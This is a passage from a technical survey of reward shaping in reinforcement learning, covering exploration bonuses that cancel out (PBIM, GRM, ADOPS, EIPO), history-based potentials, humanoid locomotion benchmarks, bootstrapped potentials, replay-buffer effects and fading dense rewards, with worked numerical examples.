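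Learning the weights also requires the agent to receive some task reward. An agent balancing a pole soon receives the penalty for a fall and can learn which weights delay it. If the only task reward is at a goal the agent has never reached, the estimated gradient for the weights is zero, and they stay at their initial values. A bad shaping reward that keeps the agent away from the goal would then stay at full strength, whereas the weight in PIES would still fall to zero on schedule.

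## Exploration bonuses: novelty rewards that cancel out

Even when a designer has no advice to give and cannot guess which states are promising, the agent can be rewarded for going where it has not been. Such an exploration bonus depends only on the agent's own experience, so the same formula works in a maze and in a video game. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts most of these bonuses into rewards for visiting novel states and rewards for reducing the agent's uncertainty about what its actions will do.

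### How a program measures novelty

The simplest method counts the visits n(s) to each state s and gives a bonus of c/n(s), where c is a constant. In the chain of four states, entering B earns c the first time, c/2 the second time and c/3 the third.

Counting visits works badly when the agent almost never sees exactly the same thing twice, as with camera images. Some methods therefore count visits to similar states, and others use prediction error as the bonus. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module trains a neural network to predict what the agent will observe next, and the bonus is the size of the network's error. Random network distillation (RND) gives the same observation to two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output. The bonus is the difference between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and usually large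 for unfamiliar ones.

These bonuses don't cancel because they aren't differences of potentials. An agent that goes from A to B and back collects a bonus at both squares, with no negative reward to offset them. The bonuses also fall outside the 1999 theorem, where F depends only on the move from s to s′, because a count-based bonus gives the same move a different reward each time. That change alone wouldn't prevent cancellation, since potentials that change during training also cancel.

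### Why a shrinking bonus can still do harm

A novelty bonus usually shrinks as the agent gains experience, but it doesn't always disappear. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for prediction error and can watch a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time, so the bonus never settles below 0.25. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Random network distillation (RND) is less prone to it because its target is a fixed function of the observation, but new observations can also keep its bonus above zero.

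*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a small world where the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot at the top of the map. Dots appear at new random places in a corridor at the bottom in every episode, so the corridor always looks a little different. Agents with the RND bonus explored the corridor and did worse than agents with the task reward alone.

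Other bonuses persist because the program resets the visit counts every episode. Forbes and colleagues used such a bonus in DoorKey, an 8 by 8 grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The bonus is c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s in the current episode, so it is as large in the last episode as in the first.

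This bonus can make waiting worthwhile. If the goal is one move away, waiting one step reduces the agent's return from the goal by 1 − γ. On a square the agent has entered once, the first wait earns a bonus of c/2, the second c/3, and so on. With c = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the first wait earns 0.0025 but loses 0.01, so the agent should go straight to the goal. With c = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the first three waits earn 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063, and each loses at most 0.005, so the best policy under the combined reward is no longer the fastest one.

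An agent that stops exploring too soon can keep behavior it learned from a novelty bonus after the bonus vanishes, as it can with any other reward that a designer switches off. Bahrpeyma lists the relation between how fast a reward adapts and how stably the agent learns as an open question in the field.

### Repaying the bonus at the end

Forbes and colleagues' first correction, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last step. In an episode of N steps with bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, the reward on the last step is

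−[F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

instead of the bonus for that step. The divisions by γ make up for discounting, since a late repayment would otherwise count for less than the early bonus.

Suppose an agent in the chain goes from A through B and C to the goal, with γ = 0.9. It receives a bonus of 1 for each of the first two moves. On the last move it receives −(1/0.81 + 1/0.9), or about −2.35. The discounted total of these rewards is 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × (1/0.81 + 1/0.9) = 0.

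Novelty rewards that cancel out are also a form of potential-based shaping, although the designer doesn't have to write down the potential. The final potential depends on the bonuses the agent has collected and is just large enough to cancel them, whereas an ordinary potential must be set to zero at the end.

PBIM preserves the optimal policies because, from any step t onwards, the future bonuses and their deductions cancel. Only the deduction for bonuses the agent has already received remains, and the agent's next action can't change that amount. The proof requires that episodes end and that a bonus never depends on actions taken after it. Count-based bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND satisfy the second condition. Rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent's actions have over its future states, generally don't.

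Most bonuses are positive, so cancelling them at the last step usually produces a large penalty. The agent may then learn for a while that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though in a task with a goal those are the states it should be looking for. A normalised version subtracts the recent average bonus from each bonus and cancels the adjusted bonuses at the end, so the rewards average about zero on every step, including the last.

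### Repaying it sooner

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalise the method by letting the designer choose when each repayment falls due. In generalized reward matching (GRM), the reward at step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ/γ^(t−i),

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t, and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus have to add up to 1, and no repayment may come before its bonus. With the same conditions on the bonus as before, any such schedule preserves the optimal policies. PBIM is the schedule that puts every repayment on the last step.

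In the experiments, the agent repays each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or on the last step if the episode ends first. With D = 1, the run through the chain earns 1 for the first move, 1 − 1/0.9 = −0.11 for the second and −1/0.9 = −1.11 for the third. The discounted total is again 0. Except on the last step, setting D = 1 is equivalent to shaping with a changing potential equal to the most recent bonus divided by γ. The agent gains by moving to a less familiar state and loses by moving to a more familiar one.

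The table shows DoorKey results for the weakest and strongest of three settings. Agents trained with PPO for 10 million steps. An agent counted as converged if it always reached the goal in time during the last part of training.

| Added reward | Steps to converge, c = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Episode length | Steps to converge, c = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
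| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.39 million | 36.2 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

In the stronger setting, the agent with the plain bonus reached the goal but took 62 steps. When each bonus was cancelled ten steps later, the agent took about 38. Without any bonus, the agent hardly ever reached the goal.

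The agent with normalised repayment at the end still took 51 steps, so its learned policy was well short of optimal. This happened even though its reward has the same optimal policies as the task, as the theorem guarantees. Forbes and colleagues suspect that a very late repayment can mislead an agent so badly that it doesn't reach the optimal policy in reasonable time.

The reported spread is across 16 copies of the world running in parallel, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Some variation seems likely, because the agent that repaid the bonus after one step without normalisation never converged in the middle setting (c = 0.02) but found the shortest route of all in the stronger setting.

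A second test used the cliff from the first section, with Q-learning and an RND bonus. The experimenters made the RND network learn extremely slowly so that the bonus would not fade. In Forbes and colleagues' first version, agents with the plain bonus or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal in 4,000 episodes, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as agents without a bonus. In the second version, agents with the plain bonus took about 4,000 episodes to learn to reach the goal, compared with about 500 for agents without one. A bonus can help little in such a small world, so the test shows only whether a correction limits the harm.

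### How a correct repayment can cancel the help

Under either schedule, future corrected rewards add up to the same amount whatever the agent does next. They therefore don't change the average update of a policy-gradient method that uses full returns, and the same is true of a fixed potential. The corrected bonus would not help an agent that could evaluate its actions accurately learn where to go.

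The bonus helps only while the agent overestimates the value of new squares. At first, the agent has learned that a new square brings a reward but not that a later penalty will cancel it, so it goes to the new square and may find the key there. Forbes and colleagues present the delay in the penalty as an advantage because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonuses have no net value.

Subtracting a bonus early gives the agent less time to learn from it. Neighbouring states often have similar bonuses, so with D = 1, subtracting the previous bonus cancels most of the new one. If two successive bonuses are both 1 and γ is 0.995, the agent receives a net bonus of −0.005 on the second step. This is consistent with the slow learning in the table's last row. PBIM may have the same problem in the weaker setting, where it converged later than the plain bonus even when normalised. Forbes and colleagues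 think the agent learned that bonuses are later subtracted before it had solved the task.

Because of discounting, the penalty that cancels a novelty bonus must be larger the later it comes. In DoorKey with γ = 0.995, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode requires a penalty of about 25 at the end. With γ = 0.99, it requires about 620, and games can last much longer than 640 steps.

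### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested the corrections on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game with the ladder and the key. Random play rarely scores there, so an agent needs the bonus to learn anything. The experiments used PPO with RND, episodes of up to 4,500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus.

With these numbers, a bonus of 1 at the start of the longest episodes requires a later penalty of more than 10¹⁹ to cancel it. Agents with PBIM almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored. Normalisation didn't help. There was only one run of each version, but the size of the penalty makes it unlikely that another run would have succeeded.

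GRM avoids the enormous deductions, but it also did worse than the plain RND bonus. Even with the best delay tested, D = 1, its scores over ten runs were significantly lower than RND's, both with and without normalisation. The experimenters also tried an approach modelled on PIES, fading the bonus linearly to zero by the middle of training. These agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The original PIES keeps its advice out of the reward, so this result is stronger evidence against fading the bonus in this game than against PIES itself.

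### Adjusting only the harmful bonuses

A correction that makes every bonus total the same also removes harmless bonuses. In an extreme example from the 2025 paper, the bonus on every step equals the task reward. This doubles every policy's return, so it can't change which policy is best, but GRM would still cancel it.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) leaves such a bonus alone and intervenes only when a bonus would change the agent's preference. It needs separate estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses under the current policy. Let V_task and V_bonus be the values of the current state, and Q_task the task value of the chosen action. The method first calculates

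gap = V_task + V_bonus − [Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′)],

which is how far the action falls short of the policy's usual total. It then adds a correction to the bonus F:

- min(0, gap − ε) if Q_task is less than V_task
- max(0, gap) if Q_task is at least V_task

Here ε is a tiny positive number. The first line stops bonuses from making an action that is worse than usual for the task look as good as usual, and the second stops them from making any other action look worse than usual.

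For example, let V_task be 8 and V_bonus be 2, for a total of 10. Suppose an action has a task value of 7, an immediate bonus of 1 and discounted later bonuses worth 2.7, for a total of 10.7. The gap is 10 − 10.7 = −0.7, so the correction lowers the immediate bonus from 1 to just under 0.3. If the immediate bonus were only 0.1, the action's total would be 9.8, and the method would leave the bonus unchanged.

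ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and its bonuses may depend on later actions. The proof instead assumes accurate values and a learner that settles only on "stable" policies. The second assumption matters if, for example, a large bonus makes an agent always take the worse of two actions. The correction raises the better action only enough to tie with the worse one, so the agent has no reason to switch. Once the agent takes the better action some of the time, V_task rises above the worse action's value, and the correction makes the better action strictly preferable. Without the assumption, a learner that never tries the better action could keep taking the worse one.

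The value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried ADOPES, a version that starts with the plain bonus and phases in the full correction. Over 20 runs each, both versions clearly beat the fading bonus. ADOPES also beat plain RND, with a difference that would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 if the methods were equally good (p = 0.038). These results, from a single game, suggest that the correction can preserve the bonus's help. They don't show that the agent's policy was optimal, because the bonus could still distort a policy that scores higher.

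### Making task performance a constraint

Chen and colleagues leave the bonus as it is and restrict the policies the agent may choose. Their objective is to

maximise task return + bonus return, subject to task return = the highest possible task return.

In the six-square maze with a bonus of 0.2 for entering B, the constraint excludes pacing between A and B because pacing never earns the task reward. The best remaining policy goes to the goal through B. So the bonus can affect which of several equally good routes the agent takes, but it can't lead the agent to take a worse one. An exact solution would guarantee an optimal policy for the task, though it wouldn't preserve the whole set of optimal policies.

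The highest possible task return is unknown, so the practical method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), trains two policies in alternation. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises

(1 + μ) × task reward + bonus.

The weight μ rises when the second policy earns less on the task than the first, and falls when it earns more. In the maze, any μ above about 0.05 makes the route to the goal better than pacing.

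This approximation loses the guarantee. It uses the best task policy found so far for comparison, so if neither policy has ever reached the goal, both earn 0 and the constraint appears to be satisfied. The method also assumes that the two policies stay similar, because it uses data from one to estimate the return of the other.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that a run with one method would beat a run with another on the same game. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for a fixed RND bonus. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games μ rose during training, but in some it fell, and in *Carnival* the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus gained weight. No single fading schedule would suit all these games. The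 gains were less consistent when the Intrinsic Curiosity Module replaced RND.

### Potentials over what the agent knows

Novelty belongs to the agent's history as much as to the state it is in. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore define the potential over the whole history h of states, actions and rewards since learning began:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

For example, φ(h) can be the number of different states visited so far. The agent is then rewarded for reaching a new state, and revisiting an old one can't raise the potential.

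They prove two guarantees. The first applies to meta-reinforcement learning, where training searches for a learning algorithm that performs well on average while it explores an unfamiliar world. In this setting, any potential over histories preserves which learning algorithms are optimal.

An optimal learning algorithm may not learn the optimal policy for the world it is in. In one of their examples, a caterpillar on a weed can eat there or give up some reward to inspect a nearby bush, which is the better food source 10 per cent of the time. If the discount factor is low enough, the optimal algorithm never has the caterpillar inspect the bush, even in worlds where the bush is better. The first guarantee preserves the choice not to inspect.

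The second result applies to ordinary reinforcement learning and requires the potential to be bounded and never to fall as the history grows. Under these conditions, no learning algorithm can converge to a policy that maximises the shaped return at the expense of the task return. To see why, suppose the potential is the number of distinct states visited, the world has 100 states and γ is 0.99. Once the agent has visited every state, the potential stays at 100, so the shaping reward F is 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 on every step, whatever the agent does. In an endless task, this lowers every policy's return from that point by 100. But if the learner computes a separate return for each episode, the constant penalty can favour short episodes.

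The bound deals with the noisy TV. A running total of prediction errors never falls, but without a limit it would grow forever in front of a random screen, and the agent could keep collecting reward by watching. With a limit on the total, the reward from watching eventually runs out. Lidayan and colleagues also used a potential of this kind in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and report that it improved exploration without drawing the agent away from the task.

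## A humanoid robot: what the theorem leaves open when a neural network learns

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared plain and potential-based shaping on a simulated running robot. Earlier studies had mostly used grids and simple control tasks, and many reported that potential-based shaping made learning much faster.

The MIT Humanoid has 18 degrees of freedom. The experimenters fixed its arms and let the policy control ten leg joints. The policy is a neural network that, a hundred times a second, receives 38 numbers, including the joint angles, the body's height and speed, and the commanded velocity, and outputs a target angle for each joint. The experimenters trained it with PPO on 4,096 simulated robots at once, and 1,000 rounds of updates took about half an hour.

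The task reward is up to 10 per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the commanded turning rate. Small penalties discourage jerky or forceful movements, and the robot loses 100 if it tips over or collides with itself. Jeon and colleagues added three hints common in work on walking robots. They favour an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and symmetrical legs that don't turn in or out.

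Each hint is a score R(s) that is highest in the recommended posture. In the direct version, the agent receives the score itself at every step. In the potential-based version, the score is the potential, so the agent receives only the change in score from one step to the next. The experimenters tuned the weights separately for each version, settling on 5, 2 and 1 for the direct terms and 1 for each potential-based term.

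### Little extra speed, but easier tuning

In ten training runs per version, all the robots learned to run about equally well within the 1,000 rounds. The agents with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher task reward. The agents with direct shaping ended slightly below those with no shaping.

The task reward varied less between runs with potential-based shaping, with a final variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. This is weak evidence, because with ten runs on each side, one variance would have to be about four times the other to pass a standard test at the 5 per cent level, and here the ratio is only about two.

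The two methods differed more clearly when the experimenters changed the weight of one hint at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based agents performed about equally well throughout. When the hints were added directly to the reward, large weights made agents follow the hint and do worse at the task. The upright term did the most harm, because a running robot has to lean into turns and its torso naturally sways. At ten times its tuned weight, this term gives a reward of up to 50 per step, while matching the commands perfectly gives only 15.

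Even at the tuned weights, the direct version affected how the robot ran. Its average body height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6 metres that the designer had guessed was best. The potential-based agents, which also used the hint, ran at 0.639 metres.

The agents without shaping learned to run with their legs turned inward, and they often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance helped the agents avoid falls early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. Potential-based shaping therefore changed the learned gait, even though, by the theorem, it does not change the optimal policies.

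### The missing discount factor

Jeon and colleagues used the plain difference R(s′) − R(s) as the humanoid's shaping reward, leaving out the theorem's discount factor of 0.99 because training was unstable with it. With the factor included, a robot with an upright score of 0.9 would have had to raise it by more than 0.009 in a hundredth of a second to get a positive shaping reward. PPO still discounted by 0.99, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the factor out of the shaping reward gives up the theorem's guarantee.

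The earlier formula for mismatched discount factors gives the size of the departure. After the cancellation, a direct reward of 0.01 × R(s′) remains at each step. For the upright term this is at most 0.01, or 0.1 at ten times the weight, compared with 5 and 50 in the direct version. Such a small reward is unlikely to explain the straighter legs. Its size may also explain why the weights mattered so little, since the remainder was still far below the task reward after a tenfold increase.

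Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, use the same plain difference as the only reward for a four-legged robot. They asked a language model to compare simulated runs for speed, stability and smoothness, and trained a network to turn these judgements into a score for each state. The robot's reward was the change in this score. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, it performed as well as or better than robots trained on an expert's hand-written reward.

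If the designers had included the discount factor in the difference, every policy would have had the same return in an endless run, and the robot would have had nothing to learn. Without it, the return is a constant plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores. As long as the scoring function stays fixed, the best policies are therefore the same as if the robot received the score itself at every step. Chen and colleagues nevertheless rewarded the change in score to make learning faster and the final policy better. Their result supports training legged robots this way, but it can't confirm that the humanoid's hints left the task's best policy unchanged, because their robot had no separate task reward.

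### Why the learned policies can differ

Some sets of values may be easier than others for a neural network with limited capacity to represent. In the chain of four states, the optimal values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10 without shaping, and 8.1, 7 and 5 with it. Suppose the critic can only represent values that lie on a straight line. The best-fitting line is off by at most 0.03 without shaping. With shaping, the best-fitting line gives 8.25, 6.7 and 5.15, which is off by up to 0.3.

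An agent at A that looks one move ahead would then estimate 1.8 + 0.9 × 6.7 = 7.83 for going right and 0.9 × 8.25 = 7.43 for pushing against the wall. The correct gap is 0.81, but the critic's errors reduce it to about 0.4. If the designer doubles the potentials to 4 at B and 10 at C, the estimates become 7.53 for going right and 7.58 for the wall, so the agent stays where it is. The theorem still holds, but this critic can't represent the values the agent needs. A potential can also make the values easier to learn. If it equals the optimal value of every state, the critic only has to output zero.

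PPO depends on such estimates. With the humanoid's settings, the weight of later rewards in an update halves about every 11 steps, or roughly a ninth of a second, and each update uses stretches of only 24 steps. The critic has to estimate the rest of the future reward. Until it can, the agent may learn to seek gains in potential, just as it may learn to seek a novelty bonus that is later subtracted.

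Chance also affects the result. Networks start with random weights, and early falls determine which movements the agent tries next. Shaping changes those early movements, so a run with shaping and a run without it may practise different gaits from the start. Training stops after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the agent has found the best policy.

Many programs also divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread to keep them in a convenient range. Bahrpeyma notes that normalising the combined reward can change the effective scale of its parts. A potential that varies widely increases the divisor and so shrinks the task reward, while an entropy term added separately keeps its full size. The agent is then rewarded relatively more for acting randomly.

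A changing divisor also keeps the rewards from cancelling exactly. An agent that goes from A to B and back earns 1.8 and then loses 2, which cancel after discounting. If the divisor doubled between the two moves, the agent would lose only 1, leaving a net reward of 0.9 after discounting. Real divisors usually change much more slowly, so the leftover within one run is small. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring task rewards and shaping rewards separately, and normalising them separately where appropriate.

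### Adding a constant to the potential

Müller and Kudenko also tested how the constant they propose adding to the potential affects learning. In theory, the constant does not change the best policy. They express it through b, the amount it adds to the reward for an ordinary move. With γ = 0.99, it adds 100b to the reward for the move that ends an episode.

The first experiments used tabular Q-learning in a grid world, with a discount factor of 0.95 and potentials based on the distance to the goal. They covered three starting values for the table and two task rewards, with five training runs per setting. When only the goal earned a reward, just one value of b for each starting value led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When every step cost 1, the matching b sometimes worked quickly and sometimes failed completely. This b attached a large reward to any ending, including the time limit,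 and some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

Müller and Kudenko then used DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on two control tasks. They trained ten agents per setting and tested them every 500 steps.

In Cart Pole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, for at most 500 steps, and the potential is higher the more upright the pole is. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster and reached a better policy than agents without shaping, and the exact value of b within that range made little difference. With b above zero, the pole fell almost at once, even late in training.

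In Mountain Car, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the hilltop or 200 steps have passed, and the potential increases with the car's speed. The agent reliably solved the task only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it learned the best policies with b = 1.

Müller and Kudenko attribute the second result to the step cost, which b = 1 exactly offsets. The reward for ending an episode may also matter. In Cart Pole, b = 1 adds 100 to the reward for letting the pole fall and only 1 to the reward for each step that it stays up. An accurate critic's estimates would include those later additions, which are also worth 100 in total, but a new network's estimates don't. In Mountain Car, the added 100 rewards the car for reaching the hilltop. Because b changes the step reward and the reward for ending an episode together, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

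### The agent's own estimate as the potential

Since the optimal value of each state would be an ideal potential, a learner could use its current estimate of that value instead. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to ηV(s), where V(s) is the highest current Q-value in state s and η is a number the designer chooses. The target for a Q-value update becomes

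r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s).

The potential changes as V changes during training. For values stored in a table, the paper proves that repeated full updates converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final Q-values are the ordinary optimal ones minus ηV*(s)/(1 + η), so the best action in each state is unchanged.

With γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is only about 0.005. In the experiments on Atari games, the best value overall was about 2, some 400 times the limit. One reason a learner can exceed the limit is that it usually changes its estimates gradually. Suppose an agent at C can only enter the goal, for a reward of 10, and η is 2. The target is 10 − 2V(C). If the agent starts with an estimate of 0 and replaces it with the target each time, the estimates go 10, −10, 30, −50 and so on. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, they go 1, 1.7, 2.19 and eventually settle at 3.33.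 This example doesn't prove that a neural network's estimates will also settle.

Adamczyk and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs for each of seven values of η, including zero. With the best nonzero η for each game, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, but fell in 6. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the scores makes these gains larger than a designer could expect from a new run. In the combined results, the median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level.

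The potential contains no outside knowledge about the task, so the source of the gain isn't obvious. For a method that learns only state values, the paper shows that this shaping is equivalent to multiplying the step size by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. For Q-values, there is another term that depends on how much worse an action is than the best one. All the Atari agents used the same nominal step size, so tuning an ordinary learner might also give some of the improvement.

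DQN keeps two copies of its network, one that changes with every update and one that lags behind to keep the targets steady. Adamczyk and colleagues found that the rapidly changing copy worked much better as a potential, although they had expected the lagging copy to be better because it is more stable.

### Stored moves and old potentials

DQN also learns from past moves stored in a replay buffer, so the stored rewards can become outdated if the potential changes. Suppose the potentials in the chain double during training, from 2 to 4 at B and from 5 to 10 at C. The program can keep the stored rewards unchanged, recompute both potentials in each reward, or recompute only the potential of the state the agent entered.

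| Move | Old reward | Both potentials recomputed | Only the entered state's potential recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| C to B | −3.2 | −6.4 | −1.4 |
| Discounted total for the round trip | −0.38 | −0.76 | 5.74 |

Recomputing only one potential breaks the telescoping sum, because the agent gains C's new potential of 10 on arrival but loses only the old 5 on leaving. Under these rewards, pacing between B and C forever is worth about 30 from B, while going to the goal is worth 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 11.5. A learner that fits the stored rewards correctly would therefore learn to pace, as it might with an ordinary bonus.

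Recomputing both potentials preserves the cancellation, but the critic's old estimates are now wrong. When C's potential doubles, the correct value of C falls from 5 to 0, so the critic has to relearn that value after every such change.

Keeping the old rewards preserves the cancellation along each original run, but the learner samples single moves from different times instead of replaying whole runs in order. If its only samples of B to C are recent and its only samples of C to B are old, the round trip appears to earn 5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.12. If every move had the same mix of old and new samples, the average rewards would match those of an averaged potential and would still cancel, but this is unlikely when the agent's behavior has changed.

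*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a method for simulated robot arms that has to deal with this problem. A vision language model labels which of two camera images is closer to the goal, and a second network learns a potential from these labels. As new labels arrive, the program retrains the second network and then recomputes the stored shaping rewards. The program keeps the potential below 0.9 so that the reward of 1 for entering the goal is still positive after the potential is subtracted. The method learned from fewer samples in two collections of robot tasks. Bahrpeyma finds the paper's description too brief to establish whether the program recomputes both potentials or only one, and so leaves the claim of policy invariance unverified.

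A designer can also change the potential only at set intervals and empty the buffer each time, which avoids mixing old and new rewards but discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these choices. They didn't arise for the humanoid, because it was trained with PPO, which learns from fresh runs and then discards them. A changing potential would still have changed the values that PPO's critic was learning to predict.

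## Dense rewards faded to zero

A designer can fade out an intermediate reward without proving how it affects the best policy. The training reward is R + wF, where R is the task reward, F is a dense reward (one that arrives at almost every step) and w falls from 1 to 0.

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues used this kind of schedule to train simulated wrestlers. Dense rewards first helped the wrestlers learn to stand and move, then gradually faded until only the result of the match counted.

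Once w is zero, F no longer affects which policy is best, but training continues from a policy and any learned value estimates that F has already affected. PIES avoided part of this problem by keeping its advice out of the reward, whereas here the agent learns from F directly.

### Two actions and a fading bonus

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. On the task, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9, but B also carries a bonus of 0.5. If the bonus is multiplied by a weight w, B is worth 0.9 + 0.5w in total, so it is the better choice while w is above 0.2. Once w falls below 0.2, A is the better choice.

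The policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each action, and the softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities. With two actions, only the gap z between the logits matters, and the better action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the agent follows the exact policy gradient, the average update without any sampling noise. The better action's logit then rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the better action's value minus the worse one's, and the other logit falls at the same rate. The gap therefore changes at the rate

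2p(1 − p)Δ, with Δ = 0.1 − 0.5w.

After the fade, Δ is 0.1. With a step size of 1, an agent at p = 0.5 widens the gap by 0.05 per update. If the bonus has driven p down to 0.001, the gap grows by 0.0002 per update, about 250 times more slowly. Climbing from 0.001 back to 0.5 takes about 5,100 updates, compared with about 125 to go from 0.5 to 0.95.

The length of the fade also affects the final policy. The rate above implies that z + (e^z − e^−z)/2 changes by exactly Δ per unit of training. The final policy therefore depends only on the number of updates and the bonus's weight summed over those updates. The table shows this for an agent that starts at p = 0.5 while w falls linearly from 1 to 0.

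| Length of the fade in updates | p when the fade ends | Further updates until p is 0.5 again |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 15,000 |

A slower fade entrenches the worse action further, because w spends more updates above 0.2. Fades with the same total weight end at the same policy, whatever their shape. For example, a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, has the same total weight as a straight line of the same length. Switching the bonus off abruptly after 100 updates also gives the same policy at update 200 as fading it over all 200.

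If the two actions are equally good on the task, Δ is zero once the bonus is gone. The gap then stops changing, and p keeps the value it reached under the bonus. Q-learning kept choosing the same route in the six-square maze for a similar reason.

A real policy-gradient agent has to estimate these updates from samples, which makes recovery even harder. At p = 0.001, only about one in ten batches of 100 actions contains the better action. PPO and similar methods scale their updates differently, so the factor of 250 won't apply to them exactly, but they also rarely sample the better action when its probability is this low.

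A value-based learner may recover much faster from the same bonus. Suppose a Q-table holds the correct values with the bonus included, 1 for the better action and 1.4 for the worse one. When the bonus stops, each further try of the worse action moves its entry towards 0.9, its value without the bonus. With a step size of 0.1, the entry falls below 1 after 16 tries, and the agent switches. This works only if the entry for the better action is roughly right. If early experience had left that entry at 0.8, the agent would have to try the better action again to learn that it is worth 1.

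### When a slow fade is safer

The bonus in this example works against the task. A dense reward can also help the agent find a task reward that it would otherwise rarely reach, and fading the dense reward slowly may then be safer.

Suppose the goal is ten moves away and a single wrong move ends the run. An agent that makes the right move with probability q at each step reaches the goal with probability q¹⁰, which is about 1 in 1,000 when q is 0.5 and about 35 per cent when q is 0.9. For each of the ten choices, the strength of the task reward's training signal for the policy is proportional to q¹⁰(1 − q), so it is about 70 times stronger at 0.9 than at 0.5.

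A dense reward for every correct move can raise q from 0.5 to 0.9 even if the agent never reaches the goal in the meantime. If the designer removes this reward when q is 0.6, the agent reaches the goal in only 0.6 per cent of runs, and learning almost stops. A longer fade keeps the dense reward in place until the agent earns the task reward often enough to learn from it alone.

Many dense rewards help in some states and mislead in others, so a single fading schedule may be too fast for some of the agent's choices and too slow for others. An agent that reaches the task reward before the fade ends may also later stop reaching it, as happened with the fading novelty bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

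### Following the best policy as the reward changes

One argument for fading is that each small change in the reward should need only a small change in the policy. *Task Phasing* (Bajaj, Sharon and Stone, 2022) sets out when this holds.

Suppose a learner can find the best policy within a limited KL divergence of its current one. If it has the best policy for the current weight on the dense rewards and the designer lowers that weight slightly, the learner can find the new best policy as long as it is within that limit. The designer can then lower the weight again. If the best policy changes continuously with the weight, small enough steps keep each new best policy within reach, and the learner has the best policy for the task when the weight reaches zero.

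The condition fails in very simple cases. In their counterexample, a demonstrator goes right, so the dense reward gives 2 for going right, while the task reward is 1 higher for going left. As the weight on the dense reward falls past one half, the best policy jumps from always going right to always going left. However gradually the designer fades the dense reward, the whole jump happens in one step, and in the worst case retraining after that step is as hard as starting from scratch. The best policy in the two-action example jumps in the same way at w = 0.2.

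Bajaj and colleagues also prove that the task return of the best policy never falls during the fade. Let π be the best policy at weight w and π′ the best at a lower weight w′. Write T and T′ for their task returns and D and D′ for their returns from the dense reward. Each policy is best at its own weight, so

wD + T ≥ wD′ + T′ and w′D′ + T′ ≥ w′D + T.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w − w′)(D − D′) ≥ 0, so D is at least D′. The second inequality then implies that T′ is at least T.

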